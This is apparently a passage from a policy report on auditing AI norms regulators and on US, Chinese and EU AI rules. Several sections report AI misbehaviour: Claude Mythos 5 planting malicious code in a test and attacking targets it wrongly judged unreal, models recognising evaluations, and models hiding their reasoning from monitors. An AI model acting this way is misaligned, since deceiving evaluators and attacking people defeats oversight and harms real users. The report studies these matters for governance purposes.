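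Giving the old and new models the same prompts can reduce the sample size needed. If 10% of prompts went from an unfair answer to a fair one and 5% went from fair to unfair, about 470 prompts would be enough. The auditors would first have to estimate those percentages in a pilot.

These samples measure compliance across all topics together. To detect the same change on tariffs alone, the auditors would need a full sample of prompts about tariffs. If they tested 20 topics separately at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

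### Other explanations for a change

A rise in compliance would not prove that the rule caused it. Developers release new models every few months, and a newer model might handle political questions better even without the rule. Public criticism might also have persuaded companies to act. If some companies started adapting when the norms body published its first draft, a comparison that began on the rule's official start date would underestimate the rule's effect.

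A disagreement about Anthropic's Claude models shows how hard such a change can be to explain. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software developer's project. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government research organisation that ran the test, disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware that they were being evaluated.

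The auditors could compare assistants in a country with the rule to the same assistants in countries without it. This would fail if developers used one model everywhere, because the rule would change the answers in both places. The norms body could instead divide its topics at random and apply the rule to half of them six months early. If answers improved more on those topics, the rule would be the most likely reason. But training a model to be fair about tariffs may also change how it discusses immigration, which would shrink the difference between the two halves. With only 20 topics, the result would also be imprecise however many answers the auditors collected.

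### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes an audit may behave better than it does with ordinary users. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations look for behaviour the developer did not intend.

That figure comes from a test very different from an audit of political answers. A single question about tariffs looks much like something a user would ask, so a model might be less likely to detect that it is being tested. But detection could still distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. If the new model detects test questions more often, its score could rise while its answers to real users stay the same.

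Auditors might try to read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, explains that this is becoming less reliable because recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their steps and are better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when told to. The researchers did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

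A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not excuse a bad answer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the July incident in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation. In an audit of political answers, auditors would therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one.

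Auditors could best check a good test result by grading a sample of real conversations. If an assistant scored 90% on test prompts and 70% with real users, the auditors would have reason to distrust the test. They would need users' consent or strict privacy rules to read the conversations, and graders would have to allow for real users asking easier or harder questions than the auditors did.

### Reviewing evidence the public cannot see

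Auditors of a regulator that sets AI norms would have to ask readers to trust conclusions based partly on secret prompts and private conversations. Outside reviewers of AI companies already face this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. These are voluntary reviews of a company, so they are only indirect evidence of how a statutory audit of a regulator would work.

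*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers' only evidence was the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

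The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who had read only that version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

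Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors.

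METR could still publish its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted evidence and list important evidence it could not discuss. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a small but telling difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Both were defensible, but the public one sounded more certain. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"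 would have been more informative.

Readers of such a review learn what a competent outsider believes and how far that belief depends on withheld evidence, but they cannot check the reasoning. An audit of the norms body should therefore describe each kind of withheld evidence and say whether the verdict would change without it. The body could request redactions, but the audit office should decide whether to make them. The two party-chosen advisers who check test results for the committee could also read the full audit and say publicly whether the published version summarizes it fairly.

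The auditors should also publish any changes to their findings. In May, METR (2026) released both its original and its updated review of an earlier Anthropic report, with an appendix setting out the differences. METR had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. If the norms body persuaded its auditors to soften a finding, legislators could use a similar record to judge whether the body had offered new evidence or only complained.

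### Whether auditors end up making policy

Critics of performance audits object that judging "effectiveness" invites auditors to second-guess policy. Auditors, like regulators, are unelected, and a damning report can force a change that the auditors had no power to order. Hillier told the Lords that her committee examines how well a policy is carried out, not the policy itself. That distinction is fairly clear for staffing and budgets but much less clear for political fairness.

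Auditors, like judges, could properly report that the body had failed to follow its own threshold for main positions, but proposing a different threshold would be making policy. Recommending that the body test more questions about immigration falls somewhere in between, because the choice of topics affects which assistants look biased.

Measurement can also change policy even when auditors recommend nothing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. A norms body that expected auditors to count the positions in each answer might favour long lists of positions over clear explanations. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee warned that, for regulators in general, the wrong measures create perverse incentives. But it also objected to regulators "marking their own homework",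 which is the likely alternative to an audit.

The best safeguard is to settle how compliance will be measured before the rule takes effect. The legislature or the norms body would define compliance, and the auditors would say whether it could be measured. Once the rule was in force, the auditors could report how the results would look under a 5% or a 15% threshold, without recommending either. Elected politicians could then use this evidence to change the threshold, and would have to defend the change themselves.

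### Who could do the work

Some public auditors already have experience auditing AI. In 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published guidance on auditing machine learning, and the GAO published its own framework in 2021. In 2022 the Dutch audit office examined nine algorithms used by public bodies and found that only three met its basic requirements. These efforts mostly concern government's own software, and audit offices will need the skills in any case. Caputo notes that US agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, and proposes that courts give agencies more deference if they have properly audited their AI tools.

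Other proposals would build public capacity to test AI itself. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in 2021 that governments should invest in measuring and monitoring AI systems so that they need not rely on companies for information. In 2022, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a national board to oversee and accredit outside auditors of AI systems. The board would mainly help with audits of companies, but the same trained people could also help audit a regulator.

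Britain has some of this capacity in AISI, which could lend the NAO software and technical staff. But AISI is part of the science department and therefore not independent of the government, so the NAO should choose the prompts and the graders itself.

Grading would take only about 830 hours in total if two people from each camp spent five minutes on each of 2,500 answers. Specialists who can tell whether a model has recognized the test would be much harder to find than graders, and the audit office would be more likely to keep them by maintaining a small permanent team than by forming a new one for every audit.

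## What current AI rules and bills provide

None of the main AI rules and bills in the United States, China and the European Union subjects its rule-maker to all five tools. The gaps differ by subject, because legislators have thought more about rules on catastrophic risk than about rules on values.

A rule about catastrophic risk is meant to stop an AI model from helping to kill people or wreck infrastructure, or from escaping its developer's control. A rule about values, such as the even-handedness rule, governs how a model handles subjects on which people legitimately disagree. Most current US bills cover only catastrophic risk. In the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An assistant that campaigned against tariffs to every voter in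 the country would fall far below that threshold.

Rules about catastrophic risk still involve value judgements. The FRONTIER Act considers a model adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and people will weigh those differently. But nearly everyone agrees that mass deaths are bad, so a legislator or judge can ask whether a decision made them less likely. People agree far less about which positions on tariffs deserve consideration.

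### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign person could use two models it had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that this covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". That included some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

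Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

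Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The fact that the restriction was worldwide was also open to challenge, because it rested on a regulation tied to particular countries.

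The reasons were hard to check from outside. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards. Users could then have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. This kind of letter goes privately to one company, and Kessler said it did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

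Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what tests supported the decision, whether models still on sale had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and on what criteria. A good statement of reasons, issued with the order, would have answered most of these questions.

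An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let courts set aside arbitrary ones. A challenger has to show more than arbitrariness, such as a breach of the statute or the Constitution.

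The order ended through negotiation before any court struck it down. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes his letter, in which he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The customer's lawsuit may therefore never lead to a ruling on whether the order was lawful, although American courts sometimes decide cases about short-lived orders that the government could repeat.

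The department had a case for acting quickly, because months of consultation would have been useless if the models could write working attacks on ordinary software. Mayer Brown, though critical of the legal basis, accepts that public reports of the models' abilities gave the department some factual grounds for seeing a risk. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that major policies increasingly reached companies through private letters rather than rules that apply to everyone.

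Urgency can justify skipping consultation before the order, but it does not explain why the public still had no written finding a week later, when the models were already off.

The letter also had influence beyond the two models. The president had signed an executive order ten days earlier inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary. At the hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. On the day Lutnick relaxed the order, another developer announced that it was giving its new models to only a small group of partners at first, at the government's request.

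Lutnick's letter concerned hacking, not political opinions, and export law does not let officials punish a developer for a slanted answer about tariffs. But a developer that has seen a private letter take two products off the market may readily agree when an official suggests a friendlier answer. Courts could treat such pressure as an unlawful threat under *Vullo*, but only if someone discovered it.

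### What the July FRONTIER Act would require

On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had signed the letter to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The bill's emergency powers would have answered many of the 12 questions.

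The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains how those powers would work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

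The Secretary would have to state each order's basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it, and would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions or the risk passed. The developer could ask for an expedited administrative hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order without requiring the developer to prove the model safe. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive each order, along with a report every six months on how the Secretary was using the power. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

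These deadlines would not have ended the June shutdown sooner, since it lasted 18 days, well within the first 45. The benefit would have been a stated basis for the shutdown and a known process for lifting it. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, and the summary includes no limit on renewals. A court might take longer than 45 days to decide, so the hearing would probably matter more than the lawsuit. According to the summary, only developers would have a right to a hearing, but a customer brought the June lawsuit.

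The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but it may not prevent a repeat of the June order. Lutnick's stated ground for that order was the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A later Secretary could cite the same ground, deny that the new order concerned catastrophic risk, and use export law again. To close this gap, Congress would have to apply the same safeguards to export orders that effectively shut down a model.

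A norms body could adopt the written finding and the burden of proof, but giving it the emergency power would be dangerous. A 45-day order issued on 1 October would keep an assistant offline until the middle of November, through an American election. If the norms body had suspended the assistant over its answers about tariffs, a successful appeal in December would come too late to help voters.

The FRONTIER Act gives much less detail about the regulator that would apply its everyday rules. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, receive incident reports and license private inspectors. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates this post in a single line of its definitions, which provides that the Secretary of Commerce "shall" appoint the Under Secretary. The bill's summary mentions no fixed term, required qualifications,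 grounds for removal or separate budget.

Most under secretaries need the Senate's approval, but this one would not, because the Secretary would make the appointment. In American law, an official who can appoint someone can normally also dismiss them, so the Secretary could replace an Under Secretary who wrote an unwelcome rule, and the president could replace a Secretary who refused to do so.

The Under Secretary's regulations would at least have to go through notice and comment. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year, and the size thresholds for regulated models and companies every two years. After each threshold review, the Under Secretary would have to publish a decision and the basis for it. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, which would tend to exempt developers.

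Private companies called independent verification organizations would do much of the judging. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire one to decide whether the developer's precautions made its models' benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. A private firm would therefore make the bill's central value judgement, using methods it had proposed and the Under Secretary had approved, while being paid by the developer it was judging.

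As a safeguard against this danger, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if they stopped being so. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for verifiers and whether they remained independent. This would be a useful audit of the verifiers, but the summary does not mention any requirement for the GAO to assess the Under Secretary's performance.

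State attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the bill's reporting and verification rules. A president who told the Commerce Department to go easy on a favoured company could not stop these suits. That is a helpful backup for catastrophic risk, but it would be more worrying for a rule about political balance, since most state attorneys general are elected partisans and could each sue over answers that annoyed their own voters.

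### The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

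The clearest change to the FRONTIER Act is that Trahan's revision drops the July version's limits on state law. Those limits would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas the bill covered, and they were aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte, the July version's Republican co-leader, has not yet formally joined the revision. The revised bill still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

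Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, would add a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug makers do for a new medicine. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model could go on sale unless the Secretary found a reason to stop it. Under a licensing law, officials could block a model by delaying a decision, without ever issuing a refusal that a court or committee could examine. A licensing law therefore needs a deadline for decisions and written reasons for refusals even more than an emergency power does.

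The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November. They released a full draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text*, 2026). The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They were still asking for comments when they released the outline, so the provisions on appeals and reports may change.

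This draft would replace private verifiers with government evaluators, who would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a delay they call the bill's biggest problem, though the Secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once.

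Government evaluators would be easier for Congress to question than private verifiers, and developers would not pay them. But they would be closer to the president because they would ultimately report to the Commerce Secretary, which could be a problem if a finding embarrassed a company the White House liked. The private verifiers in the other two bills are further from the White House but closer to the developers that pay them. Both arrangements would still need an outside auditor who can examine what the evaluators saw and what they reported.

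Senator Sanders's bill would create a new cabinet department and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in some emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) criticizes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably worse than current law at preventing a dangerous release.

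The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan from June, has an unusual sunset clause under which CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, would lose its powers after three years. The Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft is also unusual in touching on speech, since it would order a study of content moderation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to then, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

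### Buying "unbiased" AI in the United States

The closest American equivalent to the even-handedness rule is a purchasing policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

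In memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the executive order's principles. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts for language models. Sellers must supply at least their acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. Under the executive order, a seller that breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

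One argument for the order is that the government, like any customer, can choose what it buys. The order also responds partly to real errors, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. It relies mainly on disclosure instead of dictating answers topic by topic, so it intrudes less on developers than the even-handedness rule would.

But sellers have no published list, threshold or test for what counts as partisan. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma", though the president opposes that policy and many of his opponents support it. The president, an interested party, has thus decided which side's views are a form of bias. Suppose an agency official objects that an assistant's balanced summary of the tariff debate is partisan. The developer would have no published standard to cite in reply, and might well change the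 answer to keep the contract. If it uses the same model for everyone, private users would get the changed answer too.

Few outsiders could intervene. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about contracts from its notice-and-comment requirement. Neither the order nor the memorandum has an expiry date or requires a report to Congress on how agencies apply the principles. A seller that loses a contract can take the dispute to an administrative board or a specialized federal court. It can also raise a free speech claim, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon. A user who thinks an answer is slanted can only submit the feedback form.

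### China's rules on content

China directly regulates the values in AI answers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid, among other things, content that incites people to subvert state power or damages the national image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

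A technical standard sets numerical tests for these phrases. Under the version published in 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when testers draw 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs a bank of questions the model should refuse and a bank of questions it should answer, each with at least 500 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by training the model to avoid every sensitive subject. China adopted a national standard based on this document in 2025.

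Purely as a specification, this is better than the American guidance, because developers know how many questions to expect and what score they need. It also went through a form of consultation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the lead regulator, published a draft in April 2023 and softened it before issuing the final text. For example, the draft would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, but the final text calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

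China's regulator did not have to answer objections to its rules, and people outside the government can do little to change them. A company can sue over a fine or a refused registration, but the Administrative Litigation Law does not let courts hear direct challenges to rules of this kind. The measures are still called "interim" but have no expiry date. The regulator is also an office of the Communist Party, so its head answers to the party whose positions the rules protect.

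The Chinese example shows the risk of relying too heavily on clear criteria. A regulator can publish a draft, take comments, set exact pass marks and even test for excessive refusals, all to promote one party's views. If a norms body in a democracy favoured the governing party, precise rules would help outsiders prove it, but the proof would make a difference only if a legislature, court or auditor were willing and able to act on it.

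### The EU AI Office

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

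A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it after consulting hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and lists four risks that developers must always assess. Three also appear in the American bills: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which includes using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people.

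The European rules come closest to addressing values where the code requires developers to look for large-scale manipulation. A developer that secretly trained its assistant to turn voters against tariffs might be creating this kind of risk, but an assistant that gave one side of the debate an extra paragraph almost certainly would not. The code does not cover which positions deserve a fair summary.

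The Office faces more outside checks than any of the American or Chinese rule-makers. The Commission must give reasons for its decisions and hear a developer before fining it. The European Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, as well as check that the Commission acted lawfully. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how well the Office works and report to the European Parliament and the member states. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

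Yet the Office lacks the independence that the European court required for data protection authorities. It is a department of the Commission, which proposes EU laws, promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with the American government over trade. If an AI assistant's account of EU tariffs annoyed a commissioner, the officials investigating the assistant's developer would work for the commissioner's own institution. The Commission will also be evaluating itself in the 2028 evaluation. The European Court of Auditors could examine the Office, but the AI Act does not require it to.

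### The tools compared

The table covers five of these texts. The FRONTIER Act column describes the July bill.

| | June 2026 export order | FRONTIER Act | US guidance on unbiased AI | China's interim measures | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports to legislators** | Only general reports on export controls | Each emergency order, plus a report every six months | No specific duty | No specific duty | An evaluation by August 2028, and regular reviews of the Act |
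| **Reasons** | Legal grounds in a private letter | A basis for every order; notice and comment for rules | No duty to consult the public | A draft for comment, but no duty to reply | Reasons for every decision |
| **Courts** | Narrow grounds only | Yes, after an expedited hearing | Contract disputes and constitutional claims | Individual decisions, but not the rules | Yes, with full review of fines |
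| **Renewal** | None | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days; the regulator does not | None | None | None |
| **Outside audit** | None required | Yearly GAO report on private verifiers | None required | None required | None required |
| **Who can dismiss the head** | The president | The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss | The president | The party and state leadership | The Commission |

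None of the five requires an outside audit of the rule-maker or sets a date on which the rule-maker itself must seek renewal. Among the American drafts, only the June one proposed such a date. Politicians have directed audits at the companies instead. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo one every year, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The GAO and the European Court of Auditors can already examine these regulators, but they choose their subjects from a long list.

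Hearings depend less on what a statute requires, since American committees can question the Commerce Department whenever they like. They questioned it about the June order while it was asking for more money. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings after January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Duties to give reasons and access to courts are fairly common, but in the United States they are weaker when the government deals with values. For example, a developer accused of endangering thousands of lives would get a stated basis and an expedited hearing under the FRONTIER Act, while one accused of building a partisan chatbot would be left with a contract dispute.

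No rule or bill in the table protects the head of the regulator from dismissal by the executive, and after *Slaughter*, American courts would probably strike down such a protection. Audits don't raise this constitutional problem. The FRONTIER Act already requires the GAO to report on private verifiers every year, and one more sentence could extend that requirement to the Under Secretary.

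## How the tools affect one another

If a legislature filled every gap in that table, the regulator would have to consult the public, defend its rules in court, open its files to auditors, answer a committee's questions and win a renewal vote, often over the same decision. The tools would then start to affect one another. The evidence on such combinations comes from regulators of competition, finance, telecommunications and prisons, so applying it to AI norms is again an extrapolation.

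### Independence, accountability and the quality of decisions

In *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) tested whether more independent or more accountable regulators do better work. They studied competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 mostly wealthy democracies from 2005 to 2014. They scored each authority's statute for independence on 18 items, such as the length of leaders' terms and the grounds for dismissal. They scored it for accountability on 11 items, including whether the authority had to send plans, budgets and reports to politicians and whether parliament could summon its head.

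They measured quality using star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. It surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and adds its own staff's judgement. The ratings cover how well an authority investigates and analyses cases, not whether markets became more competitive.

An authority that was average in every respect had a 20% chance of earning at least four stars out of five. Moving it into the top fifth for independence raised that chance to just over 40%, while moving it into the top fifth for accountability cut it to 11.6%. The accountability result lost statistical significance in several versions of the analysis. Koop and Hanretty had also expected accountability to make independence more valuable, by discouraging independent officials from cutting corners. The estimate was consistent with this but too weak to confirm it.

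This is a weak argument for abolishing oversight. The accountability scale mostly counts routine paperwork for politicians and leaves out public consultation, performance audits and sunset clauses. Companies could appeal to a court in every country studied, so the comparison cannot measure what courts add. Governments might also require more reporting from authorities that already perform badly, though the researchers checked for this and found no convincing evidence.

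They offer two explanations for the negative result: reports take up staff time, and regulators may anticipate what the politicians who read the reports want. The second would be more worrying for a norms body, and harder to detect there than at a merger regulator. Lawyers broadly agree on what a competent merger investigation looks like, but no similar group could rate a list of political positions.

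### Checks on paper and in use

A forum may never use the powers a statute gives it. *The Accountability Regimes of Independent Agencies* (Biela, 2016) used 25 interviews to compare formal powers with actual practice at the financial and telecommunications regulators of Germany and Switzerland. All four regulators faced strong formal checks, with no general trade-off between those checks and their independence. But the checks worked very differently in practice, partly because the forums affected one another.

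ComCom, the Swiss telecommunications regulator, has a secretariat of three and relies on a government office to prepare its decisions. Despite this apparent dependence, ministers left it alone, and it sometimes criticized them publicly. Parliament did not examine it closely until 2015, 18 years after its creation, and by then the federal audit office had never done so. Companies appealed against nearly every decision. By the court's count, four of 46 appeals succeeded and 12 more led to limited changes. The judges had acknowledged that they lacked comparable expertise and should be cautious about overruling ComCom on technical questions. The court's review therefore made up for only part of what the other bodies might have found if they had been more active.

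Germany's economics ministry had formal power over the telecommunications regulator, but the European Commission could take legal action against Germany if ministers interfered with the regulator's individual decisions. Biela concludes that this threat effectively stopped ministers from interfering.

The German financial regulator had the opposite experience. The finance ministry could also get expert advice from the central bank, which often disagreed with the regulator. The regulator stayed close to the ministry's position to keep its influence over new laws. The second source of expertise made the ministry better informed, but also gave it more control over the regulator. A president could use a rival testing institute in the same way, by listening to whichever body took the more favorable view of the tariff entry.

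### Overlapping checks and shared blind spots

In *Accountability in the Regulatory State*, the legal scholar Colin Scott argues for overlapping oversight, using the example of privately run British prisons. These prisons answered to courts, auditors, inspectors and an ombudsman. An official called a controller also worked inside each prison and could penalize the company for breaking its contract. A controller who saw the same managers every day might become too sympathetic to them, but an inspector or auditor would probably notice.

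Scott does not want these forums to agree on everything. Auditors push a prison to save money, inspectors push it to treat people decently, and others push it to prevent escapes. He thinks governments should use this tension and adjust it when one value starts to crowd out the rest.

He also says the main weakness of overlap is that a regulator may hide the same information from several forums at once. Suppose three forums each have a 30% chance of missing a fault. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose the regulator hides the evidence from everyone in 20% of cases, and in the other cases each forum independently misses the fault 12.5% of the time. Each forum still misses 30% of faults overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but all three now miss the same fault about 20% of the time. Adding a fourth forum that relies on the same evidence would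 barely reduce that rate.

Biela's interviews suggest that shared blind spots are a real danger. In six of the relationships he examined, the forum got all or most of its information from the regulator. Forums found additional sources in four relationships and combined their strengths in three. These are one researcher's classifications of four regulators, so the contrast matters more than the exact numbers.

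A committee, a court and a citizen panel could all approve the even-handedness rule's list if the norms body gave them the same doctored survey. An auditor who obtained the original data from the polling company would add more protection than another committee reading the body's summary.

### Incompatible demands

Overlap can also harm a regulator that has nothing to hide. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, argues that people use "accountability" to mean five different things: being open about what an organisation does, facing consequences, obeying those in charge, following the rules, and responding to the people it serves. An organisation whose overseers expect different kinds of accountability may become less effective, a condition he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". His example is ICANN, which administers the internet's domain name system and attracted heavy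 criticism in its first four years.

A norms body could easily develop this disorder. Publishing its test questions would make it more open, but keeping them secret would help it meet its duty to test assistants reliably. The president might expect the body to obey on questions about tariffs. Some users might want an assistant that shares their politics, which the rule is meant to prevent.

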